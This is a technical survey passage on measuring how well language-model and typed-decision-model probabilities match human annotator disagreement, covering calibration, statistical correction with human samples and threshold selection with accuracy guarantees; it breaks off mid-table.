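If six of ten moderators give a comment one label and four give it another, a probability of 60% for the first label describes the moderators well, whichever label is right. Researchers call such disagreement human label variation. Testing whether a model's probabilities match it requires several human labels for each item. Datasets with more than one label per item typically have three to five, which gives a poor estimate of the share of annotators who would choose each label.

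### How many annotators a share needs

Suppose annotators work independently and each chooses one of two labels with fixed probabilities. The shares observed in a small group can then be far from those probabilities:

| Annotators | Chance that an 80–20 item looks unanimous | Chance that a 60–40 item gets the wrong majority | Average error in the share for a 50–50 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 35% | 0.25 |
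| 5 | 33% | 32% | 0.19 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2% | 0.04 |

The last column is also the error a perfect model would appear to make. If it predicted exactly 50% for evenly split items, its predictions would still differ from the shares observed among three annotators by 0.25 on average.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) reduced this noise by collecting 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in ChaosNLI, the dataset mentioned earlier. Most of the items come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, where annotators judge whether a statement about a context is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The rest come from αNLI, where annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. From SNLI and MNLI, the researchers took only items for which three of the original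 five annotators had chosen the most common label.

The majority label among the 100 new annotators differed from the original one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For two SNLI items, three of the first five annotators chose "definitely correct", but the new annotators agreed at very different rates. Only 7 of the 100 chose it for the statement that a woman on a bench wearing headphones was listening to music, while 50 chose it for the statement that a person gliding with a huge parachute was falling to safety.

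Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of 100 people label a sample of 200 items from each set. They compared the two groups using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The distance between the groups was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The best of nine conventional classifiers scored 0.22 and 0.31, and on MNLI none of them beat a rule that gave every label the same probability. The classifiers are now old, but the distance between the two human groups is still a useful guide to how close a prediction can come. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI, and researchers also use it to score typed decision models, which return a probability for each listed option.

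### Finding disputed items and matching the shares

The forum might want to know which comments its moderators would disagree about, or what share of them would choose each label. A model can be good at predicting one and bad at the other, so Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use two measures in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* The first, variance correlation, is based on the variance of the annotators' labels. If a share p of annotators choose "abusive", this variance is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. The measure is the correlation, across all items, between this variance and the variance calculated from the model's probabilities. The second measure is the average absolute difference between the human and model shares, which equals the total variation distance when there are two labels.

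Suppose 20% of moderators call a comment abusive and the model's estimate is 80%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases, but the estimate reverses the distribution, so the distance between the two is 0.6. The forum could still use the estimate to find comments on which about a fifth of moderators would disagree with the majority, but not to decide what the majority thinks.

The measures can also rank two models differently. If the human shares for two comments are 0.33 and 0.40, a model that estimates 0.40 and 0.33 has an average error of 0.07 but picks the wrong comment as the more disputed. A model that estimates 0.15 and 0.40 has a larger average error, 0.09, but picks the right one.

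### Earlier work on opinion surveys

The distance measure came to this research from work on simulating survey respondents. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, global issues and books they might read. They obtained each distribution in several ways and measured its average total variation distance from the real answers:

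| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages written by the model | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 simulated answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities as read | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| The same share for every option | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Unadjusted token probabilities did worse than giving each option an equal share, because they put too much weight on one option. Temperature scaling fixed much of this for GPT-4 but little for Llama. Meister and colleagues call the difference between written percentages and simulated answers a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of that gap is sampling noise, since 30 draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

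Later studies built on this result. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written percentages because of it. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) averages three written distributions and also tests estimating the distribution by counting five sampled answers.

The advantage of written percentages depends on the model's training. *BehaviorBench* found this advantage in most general-purpose models, but models trained on records of human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. Centaur-70B, one of these models, had the second-best average rank for sampled distributions and the worst for written ones. Training a model to sample also helps. After Arabi and colleagues trained their small Qwen model to sample from stated distributions, its excess error (the part that sampling noise doesn't explain) fell by 61% to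 72% on the book questions, which it had not seen in training. It fell by 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country.

### Reasoning and annotator disagreement

Ni and colleagues applied the comparison to labelling. Their tasks were to detect hate speech, to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and to say whether a Reddit comment expressed a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion (three separate yes/no tasks). For each of the five datasets, they tested 1,000 random items and 200 disputed ones, on which at least a third of the annotators had chosen the minority label.

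The tests covered models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, in three settings. In the first two, ordinary chat models, which developers had trained on human ratings, either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. The third used reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. R1 had learned from rewards for checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the smaller models had learned from R1's outputs.

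Written percentages had a higher variance correlation than sampled estimates in 95% of comparisons on random items, and a smaller distance in 92.5%. On disputed items, they had a smaller distance in 98.3% of comparisons. This is partly because the prompts differed. The model had to estimate the proportion of annotators who would choose the label for a written percentage, but give the most likely human label ten times for a sampled estimate. Even if the model estimated a 60–40 split, the correct response to the sampling prompt would be the majority label every time. Sampling was better at predicting that label.

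On disputed items, the reasoning models had the smaller distance in only 18% of comparisons with chat models. Averaging the published results for written percentages over the five datasets and all model sizes gives a less one-sided picture:

| Setting | Distance, no examples in the prompt | Distance, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, reasoning first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
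| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the reasoning models did better than chat models that answered at once but worse than chat models that reasoned first, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one right answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible answers. They read 40 cases in which R1 and the matching chat model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model's response took into account annotators with different backgrounds.

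However, none of these averages is good. The minority share on every disputed item was between a third and a half, so a rule that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.167. The test on disputed items therefore mostly favors estimates near 50%. A user who doesn't know which items are disputed couldn't apply that rule. Results on random items were mixed. The reasoning models had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons but the higher variance correlation in only 40%.

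Human labels still helped more than model size on several tasks. A small DeBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on the share of annotators who chose each label for thousands of items, had a variance correlation of 0.55 on random hate-speech items, while the best language model reached 0.46. On pairs of chatbot answers, the classifier scored 0.02 and the best language model 0.23, so neither was much use for finding the pairs that annotators disagreed about.

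### Emotion labels and recalibration

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same Reddit comments using all 28 original labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). Three to five people had labelled each comment. They all agreed on 13.6% of the comments and partly agreed on 80.0%. On the other 6.3%, no two people shared a label.

The researchers sampled 500, 1,000 and 500 comments from these three tiers and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, ten at each of four temperatures. They compared the label frequencies with the human shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 but on a different scale from the distance used for ChaosNLI. They also correlated the entropy of the two distributions to see whether the models' answers varied more on comments where people disagreed more. They then tried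 to correct the model frequencies using comments with known human shares. One method was temperature scaling, and another was isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve for each emotion to convert the model's frequency into an estimated human share.

| Model | Entropy correlation | Divergence, uncorrected | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
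| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.228 | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on this dataset | 0.471 | 0.299 | – | – |

Isotonic regression improved the estimates from three models but made Qwen's slightly worse. Qwen had started with the lowest divergence of the four, which Inoshita and colleagues attribute to its frequent "neutral" answers, since these avoided large errors. The other three labelled too many comments as disapproving, a consistent bias that a correction can remove. Even the corrected frequencies were much further from the human shares than RoBERTa's probabilities, although RoBERTa may have had an advantage if its training data included any of the test comments.

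Divergence rose from the full-agreement tier to the full-disagreement tier for every model. Some of that rise is inevitable, because three people who choose three different emotions reveal little about how 100 would divide. Even on comments with full agreement, the four language models had divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Much of the overall gap therefore comes from ordinary differences in labelling rather than from a failure to reproduce disagreement.

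The language models also had a different task from the one Ni and colleagues set. The prompt was to identify the emotions a comment expressed, not to predict how annotators would disagree, so the experiment compared the models' own decision distributions with the annotator distribution. Pooling four temperatures blurs the decision distribution, but the results at temperature 1 alone were almost the same.

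### Whether a model should imitate disagreement

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class, while a hard label records only the most common choice. Soft labels are useful in cases like the parachute example, where half of the annotators thought the statement followed from the context. Both readings are reasonable, but one person's vote would decide the majority label. Inoshita and colleagues cite Barbara Plank, who named human label variation in a 2022 paper, for the view that it reflects real differences in interpretation. Hard labels can also distort comparisons between models. The classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least, so much of the remaining difference between the classifiers' scores depended on guessing narrow majorities.

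But some disagreement is error. About 40% of the people who took the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI items failed it, although it had only five easy questions. The researchers later blocked another 14% for poor accuracy on hidden test items, where more than 95% of an earlier group had given the known answer. The remaining annotators got about 92% of these items right. The 93–7 split in the headphones example therefore looks much like the result of a few mistakes on an item everybody agrees about, but a few mistakes can't produce a 50–50 split. In a project without such screening, careless answers could account for a much larger minority.

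A model's ability to predict disagreement doesn't show what causes it. Random slips are unpredictable, so a classifier that predicts disagreement on new items, as DeBERTa did for hate speech, must have learned a systematic pattern. That pattern could reflect real differences of opinion or confusing sentences that many people misread. Asking annotators to explain their choices, or having some of them label the same items again later, would help distinguish these causes.

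If the forum told its moderators to apply a written guideline, it should investigate a 6–4 split between them instead of training a model to reproduce it. Even if the forum wants to capture the moderators' own views, the model only has to report the share of moderators who would choose each label. It doesn't have to label comments at random in those proportions.

### Using the probabilities in a statistical analysis

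Researchers often label text to answer a broader question, such as whether hate speech is more common on one platform than on another. Errors in the labels can bias the answer even if the model is accurate overall. For example, if the model misses more hate speech on one platform, hate speech will seem less common there than it is.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, combine model labels for every text with human labels for a small random sample. For each category, they calculate a corrected outcome for text i:

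ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the model's prediction, yᵢ is 1 if the human label is that category and 0 otherwise, Sᵢ is 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of selecting it for that sample. They then run an ordinary regression on the corrected outcomes:

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀỹ

where X holds the explanatory variables, such as the platform.

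Suppose the forum's moderators label a random 5% of comments, and the model gives one comment a 0.7 probability of being abusive. If the comment is outside the sample, its corrected outcome is 0.7. If it is in the sample and the moderators call it abusive, the outcome is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.7. Neither number makes sense as a label, but the average outcome over all the samples the forum could have drawn is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 6.7 = 1, which is the human label.

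The same cancellation happens for any value of gᵢ that doesn't depend on the comment's own human label, so the method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Better predictions leave smaller errors to correct with the human sample, which makes the regression more precise. Wang and Li tested two versions. Direct correction uses the language model's probability or hard label as gᵢ. Learned correction uses the human-labelled sample to fit a linear model that predicts the human label from the language model's output and the explanatory variables. The linear model is fitted on other texts to keep a text's own label out of its prediction.

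GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B wrote probabilities for three datasets: news sentences classed as factual, mixed or opinion; comments checked for hate speech; and reports of four types of protest event. The hard label was the category with the highest written probability, so the label and the probabilities came from the same reply. The table gives the typical error in the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for Qwen on the news sentences. The human sample was 100 sentences with five judgements each.

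| Method | Using probabilities | Using hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.80 | 12.27 |
| Direct correction | 9.82 | 12.40 |
| Learned correction | 11.30 | 11.51 |

Human labels alone gave an error of 12.35. Qwen's probabilities were useful when added to human labels but worked poorly as a replacement for them. Without correction, probabilities outperformed hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With either type of correction, they outperformed hard labels in all nine at the main sample sizes, reducing the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with learned correction.

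Learned correction gains less from probabilities because the fitted model can already repair some of the faults in hard labels, but it is the safer choice. On the hate-speech data, direct correction with Luna's and Qwen's probabilities gave larger errors than human labels alone, while learned correction beat human labels alone in all nine cases. Replacing hard labels with probabilities in learned correction reduced the human labelling needed by about 6% to 12% on news sentences and 7% to 11% on protest events. On hate speech the reduction was 0% to 6%, and with only 30 labelled comments, using probabilities made the results worse for two of the three models.

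Correction also adds noise. On the protest events, Luna's uncorrected probabilities gave a smaller error than the corrected ones (3.80 against 4.12). But a larger human sample would reduce only the corrected error, and a researcher without human labels can't tell how large the bias is.

Probabilities help only if they vary among texts with the same label in a way that relates to human judgement. In a simulation, Wang and Li replaced each hard label with fixed probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and the advantage under learned correction disappeared. In the real news data, sentences that a model called "factual" with a higher probability generally got more human votes for "factual". The same was true of "opinion", but not of "mixed".

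### Choosing which items people label

Wang and Li chose texts for human labelling at random within groups, without regard to the model's confidence. Their formula also allows the selection probability πᵢ to differ between items, so a researcher can select uncertain items more often. If the selections are independent, item i adds (1/πᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − gᵢ)² to the variance of the estimated total. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a calibrated probability p.

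Suppose the forum wants to estimate the share of abusive comments among 10,000 and can afford about 500 human labels. The model gives 8,000 comments a probability of 0.02 and the other 2,000 a probability of 0.5. These figures are invented:

| Sampling plan | Low-probability comments labelled | Uncertain comments labelled | Standard error if the model is calibrated | Standard error if 10% of the low-probability comments are abusive |
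|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 400 | 100 | 1.12 points | 1.55 points |
| Guided by confidence | 264 | 236 | 0.91 points | 1.62 points |

If the model is calibrated, the forum would need about 730 labels sampled with equal chances to match the precision of the guided plan. If the model is overconfident, the guided plan is slightly less precise than sampling with equal chances, because it collects too few labels where the unexpected errors are. Both plans still give correct estimates on average. Calibration therefore matters more when the probabilities are used to decide who labels what than when they are used only as predictions.

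Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence can identify the items people dispute. On the news sentences, Wang and Li found that human annotators agreed more where Luna and Sonnet 5 gave more concentrated probabilities. The relationship was weaker for Qwen, and less consistent for all three models on hate speech. Inoshita and colleagues instead suggest deciding by emotion category which labels need human validation. They advise against using a model's labels without it for any emotion where the correlation between the model's frequencies and the human shares is below 0.3. All four models had correlations above 0.6 for gratitude and below 0.3 for approval.

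Whatever rule is used to choose items for human labeling, people must also label some of the items the model is confident about. If the forum's moderators labeled only the 2,000 uncertain comments, the forum would never learn that 10% of the others were abusive rather than 2%, and its estimate would be 6.4 percentage points too low.

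## Models trained to return class probabilities directly

Token, sampled and verbalised estimates all come from models that write text. Since September 2026, several companies have offered typed decision models, which instead take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The forum could send a comment, ask "Is this comment abusive?" and compare the returned probability with its deletion threshold, without reading token probabilities, counting sampled labels or parsing a reply.

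The first of these models was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev matches existing language models on fast decisions, is "two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient", and can't hallucinate. The last claim is true only in that Jev can't return an option the caller didn't list. It can still give a wrong option a high probability.

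According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe wants answers with a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. The company therefore intends the number as a correctness probability, and it does not describe the decision distribution. If Jev gives "abusive" a probability of 0.60 and the forum's software always takes the likelier option, the software will label the comment "abusive" on nearly every run.

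### Yes/no, choice and score questions

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of question. A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls "noul", returns the probability of "yes". A choice question returns a distribution over up to 255 named options. A score question returns a distribution over 2 to 10 ordered levels, such as degrees of urgency.

Brom and Li (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the single number summarising a score question is the average level, weighted by the probabilities. If a model gives levels 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 2, even though the model gave level 2 no probability.

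The "confidence" field can also be mistaken for the probability of the top option. Jev calculates it as (kp − 1) / (k − 1), where p is that probability and k is the number of options. With four options, a top probability of 0.70 gives a confidence of 0.60, and a forum that applied its 0.95 threshold to this field would in effect require a probability of 0.9625.

### What is public about Jev, Laya and OpenAI's service

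TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published Jev's architecture, size, training data or reward. Users can access the model only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimal places.

Laya has public weights, so Brom and Li could describe how it scores options:

1. The software builds one sequence from the question, the options and the text to be judged, and puts a marker in front of each option.
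2. An encoder, a network that reads the whole sequence at once instead of from left to right, computes a list of numbers for every position.
3. A smaller network combines information across positions and turns the numbers at each marker into a score for that option.
4. The softmax function, with a temperature, turns the scores into probabilities.

Laya uses the same scoring function for every option, so the caller can change the number of options without retraining it. Unlike a token estimate, it assigns no probability to other text. However, the options' probabilities sum to one even when none of the options fits. Sharma and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions and found that Jev was nearly as confident as usual. When they added "none of the above", Jev chose it only about half the time.

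Laya's code shows that its developer trained it with proper scoring rules, which makes calibration the goal of training but doesn't guarantee it on new material.

According to OpenAI's documentation, questions sent to its Decisions API can contain text, images or structured data. The model researchers have tested through this API, gpt-6-luna, is also on OpenAI's list of general models, so a typed interface doesn't prove that the model behind it was built only for decisions.

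### Bags of tokens with known probabilities

*Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on questions with exact answers. One set described bags of coloured tokens (counters, not pieces of text). Suppose a bag holds 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow, and someone draws one at random. A program can ask four yes/no questions, such as "Is the drawn token red?", or one multiple-choice question about the colour. The answers below are invented for illustration.

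| Answer | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Sum | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | – |
| Four yes/no questions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.075 |
| One choice question | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| Yes/no answers divided by 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.040 |

The yes/no answers add up to 1.30, which proves that some of them are wrong even if nobody knows what is in the bag. Let qᵢ be the answers and pᵢ the exact probabilities. The exact probabilities add up to one, so

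|Σqᵢ − 1| = |Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)| ≤ Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ|

The total error is at least 0.30, so the average over four colours is at least 0.075. Here the average is exactly 0.075, because all four errors are in the same direction.

Probabilities that add up to one can still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The interface makes the choice answers add up to one, but their average error is twice as large. The check also works only when exactly one option is true. A comment can be both spam and abusive, so the forum's separate yes/no answers could correctly add up to more than one.

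The researchers then turned the probabilities into decisions, using thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They counted a decision as wrong if the exact probability would have led to the opposite one. For example, at a threshold of 0.7, the choice answer of 0.90 for red makes a program act when it shouldn't. They compared the models with a base-rate rule that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. Two other sets of questions, about star ratings and chat logs, also had exact answers.

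Over all three sets, gpt-6-luna's decisions were wrong 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions and 16.5% of the time with choice questions. The base-rate rule, which ignores the text, was wrong 13.9% of the time. A developer who tested only choice questions would conclude that the model was worse than this rule and miss how accurate it was with yes/no questions. The model may have treated "What color is the drawn token?" as a request for the best answer and put too much probability on the most common colour.

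On the bags, four systems were more accurate with choice questions than with yes/no questions, including one of Perplexity's models and one of Microsoft's. For 3 of the 13 systems, both types led to more wrong decisions than the base-rate rule. Most of the inaccurate answers still rose and fell with the exact probability, but on the wrong scale. After the researchers fitted a temperature on half of the bags, every system except one small open model beat the base-rate rule on the other half with at least one question type.

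These questions state the counts, so they test whether a model can turn them into a world probability. A model that does well on them may still be poorly calibrated on comments, which contain no such numbers.

### A repair that does not carry over

The last row of the table shows a possible fix that needs no labelled data, which is to ask a yes/no question for each option and divide each answer by the sum of all the answers. On the bags, it reduced the error of the choice answers for 10 of the 13 systems and increased it for none.

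Zhou and colleagues then tried the repair on ChaosNLI, comparing the probabilities with the shares of 100 annotators who chose each label. It increased the error for five systems, all of which it had helped on the bags. One was gpt-6-luna, whose yes/no answers had an average error of 0.306 on the human labels, compared with 0.260 for its choice answers. For four of the five, the yes/no answers were less accurate even before they were divided by their sum, so the division couldn't help much. Fitting a temperature to labelled items reduced the average error of the original choice answers from 0.201 to 0.163 and improved all 13 systems.

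The sum-to-one check also didn't help in choosing between yes/no questions and two-option choices such as "red" against "another colour". Picking whichever type came closer to a sum of one for each system did no better than always using yes/no questions. The check did expose one severe failure in gpt-6-luna, whose two-option answers had a sum that differed from one by 1.76 on average. This implies an average error of at least 0.44 per colour.

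A test result can also go out of date. Between versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev, the average error of its choice answers on the bags fell from 0.210 to 0.037, while the error of its yes/no answers hardly changed. Liquid's d1-ultra was more accurate with yes/no questions in its first run. About 11 days later, under the same model name, it showed no clear difference in one run and was more accurate with choice questions in another.

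### Whether related answers agree

Coherence means that a model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (September 2026) tested the coherence of a typed decision model on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and which of the three applied. They also put these questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, which allowed them to compare the typed decision model with two of the older estimates.

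| Check | Jev | Qwen, token estimate | Qwen, verbalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one for "is X" plus "is not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |
| Average sum of the three "is X" answers | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between yes/no and choice answers | 0.091 | 0.131 | not tested |

Jev was the most coherent on negation, but its errors were too large to be noise. Repeating an identical request changed the answer by only 0.012 on average, and noise of that size would produce a distance of about 0.013 in the first row. The errors arose mainly because Jev tended to give single labels too much probability, averaging 0.38 instead of the correct one third. They were largest where Jev was uncertain, which is where a threshold near 0.5 matters most.

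Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, split one decision into two steps. On 2,500 examples from three datasets, Joy asked Jev and Laya to choose directly among all the specific categories, such as "pay bill". Separate questions asked for a broad category, such as "banking", and for a specific category within each broad one. Multiplying the answers gives a second estimate for every specific category:

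P(specific) = P(broad) × P(specific, given broad)

The broad probabilities should also equal the sums of the direct specific probabilities, but they did not. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.219 to 0.349 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 0.424 to 0.689 for Laya.

For example, when asked directly about the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. When asked for a broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" zero, although the dataset lists bill payments under banking. Multiplying by that zero gives the right answer a probability of zero as well. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from ambiguous category names, not from the model's arithmetic.

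Splitting the decision lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on all three datasets. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests to an assistant, Jev's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 68.1% and Laya's rose from 23.1% to 44.4%. A developer can't tell from the probabilities alone which procedure will work better.

### Calibration on public datasets and new rules

Evidence suggests that Jev is well calibrated on ordinary datasets. For direct questions, Joy measured an expected calibration error of 0.020 on CLINC150 and 0.036 on MASSIVE, a set of commands to a voice assistant. Brom and Li gave Jev five options per MASSIVE command and found an error of about 0.02 in both English and Portuguese, with an AUROC of about 0.90. They also cite a study by Deußer and colleagues that found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets.

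TypeSafe states that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. In the Portuguese test, 724 of the 728 answers with that probability (99.5%) were right. This is consistent with calibration, because rounding turns probabilities of 0.995 or higher into 1.00.

Sharma and colleagues object that such public datasets are common in training data. They wrote programs that generate new items and derive the right label from a stated rule. In one task, a support ticket's priority is its basic urgency, plus one level if the customer is angry and another if the customer is on the top service plan. Jev was the most accurate of the typed models on this task, but rewording the rule changed its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

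Jev was also underconfident on the main tasks, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. When some errors are worse than others, acting on underconfident probabilities can give worse results than taking the top answer. Suppose missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an email with phishing probability p is then worthwhile if 20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21, which is 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate. On ticket priority, where setting the level too low was twice as bad as setting it too high, acting on Jev's probabilities led to a loss of 2,300 units per 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,080 for taking its top answer.

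But Jev could also be overconfident when information was missing, and a single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. When the researchers removed the customer's service plan from the tickets, two priority levels fitted equally well, yet Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, went further by constructing items whose exact class probabilities they knew, without stating the odds in the text. They simulated peer review, company defaults and the leaking of a secret. In the last of these, an AI worker may hide a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name, and does so half the time. The model sees the file name and a range of m letters that contains the secret. If the letter at that position falls in the range, its probability is 1/m if the worker hid the secret there and 1/26 if the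 letter is random. The probability of a leak is then

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

or 0.765 for a range of eight letters. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is zero. The models had to infer the position from examples.

The researchers gave eight typed decision models and eight general models 25 labelled examples, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their probabilities from the exact ones, which is the average log loss that a model could still avoid. A general model had the lowest divergence in each of the three simulations: GPT-5.6 Terra in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two. But of the 14 results that no rival beat on both price and accuracy, 10 came from typed models. Their advantage here was mainly price, so a user who labels few items may do better with a general model.

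### Thresholds with an accuracy promise

Suppose the forum wants at least 95% of its automatic labels to be right and will send all other comments to moderators. It could take 1,000 comments with known labels, start with a low threshold and raise it until 95% of the labels above it are right. This point-estimate rule meets the target on those 1,000 comments by construction, but new comments are likely to be different.

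If 400 comments pass the threshold and 381 of the labels are right, the observed accuracy is 95.25%. A threshold with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would do at least that well 47% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the threshold will deliver the promised 95%. The evidence is weaker still because the search stops at the first threshold that looks good enough, which may be one where the sample happened to contain few errors. The chosen threshold's true accuracy is usually close to 95%, but it is below 95% about half the time.

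The Learn then Test method adds a margin for chance. It starts with the highest threshold that enough comments pass. It then calculates the probability of getting at least the observed number of correct labels among those comments if the true accuracy were only 95%. If that probability is at most 5%, it accepts the threshold and tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold it accepted. If 400 comments pass, at least 388 of their labels (97%) must be correct.

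The method guarantees that the chosen threshold will miss the target accuracy for at most 5% of the samples the forum could have drawn. Even with no errors, it needs 59 comments above the threshold to guarantee 95% accuracy, and 299 to guarantee 99%.

Brom and Li compared the two rules in 190 evaluations with different models, languages, subjects and accuracy targets. In each evaluation, they treated a labelled dataset as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample and checked its accuracy on the full dataset. They counted a rule as failing if its threshold missed the accuracy target in clearly more than 5% of samples. The point-estimate rule failed in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none.

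| Model | Samples that missed the target, point estimate | Samples that missed the target, Learn then Test | Items decided per 1,000, point estimate → Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 → 478 |
| Laya as released | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 → 89 |
| Laya after fine-tuning | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 → 652 |

The safer rule sends more items to people. When no threshold qualifies, it sends them every item, and the researchers count that as meeting the guarantee. This partly explains the low rates for the released version of Laya.

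The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Brom and Li tested the thresholds on MASSIVE commands from outside the original sample, the Learn then Test guarantee failed in two of six cases. In one, the model's accuracy had fallen only from 97.5% to 96.5%, but 30% of the thresholds missed their 99% target. Typing errors caused Jev's 95% guarantee to fail in 9 of 12 tests, even with Learn then Test.

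Changing the language had a similar effect. The researchers chose thresholds for Jev on English commands, using a related rule with a safety margin, and the 95% guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Jev's expected calibration error stayed at or below 0.030 in all of them, so low calibration error did not ensure that the guarantee held. The forum would need to choose its threshold using labelled comments that resemble its current traffic, including the misspellings, and choose it again when the traffic or the model changes.

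## Recovering hidden probabilities from changes in the label

A user who sees only labels can still learn about the probability behind a label by changing something and checking whether the label changes. For the forum's two labels, let the hidden margin m be the logit of "abusive" minus the logit of "acceptable". The hidden probability of "abusive" is then σ(m). Under greedy decoding, the model returns "abusive" if m is above zero and "acceptable" if it is below, so a single label reveals only the sign of m.

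Suppose the user can add a shift b to the margin, so that the model returns "abusive" if m + b is above zero. If the label is still "abusive" with a shift of −1 but changes to "acceptable" with a shift of −2, then m is between 1 and 2, and the hidden probability is between 0.73 and 0.88.

This inference requires the user to know the size of the shift. Some interfaces let the user set an exact shift with a token bias. With other interfaces, the user has to reword the prompt or change the penalties it states for errors, and the size of the resulting shift is unknown.

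### Threshold queries with a token bias

To test whether the hidden probability is at least t, the user adds minus the log-odds of t to the logit of the positive label:

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

The model then returns "abusive" exactly when m is at least the log-odds of t, or equivalently, when σ(m) is at least t.

The forum can apply its rule with at most two such queries per comment, without learning the exact probability. The first query adds a bias of −2.94 to "abusive", which tests a threshold of 0.95. If the label is still "abusive", the forum deletes the comment. Otherwise, a second query with a bias of +0.85 tests a threshold of 0.30 to determine whether a moderator sees the comment.

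A user who does need the probability can repeat the test, each time choosing the midpoint of the remaining range. The table shows the search for a hidden probability of 0.8, where m is 1.39.

| Query | Threshold | Bias on "abusive" | Label | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
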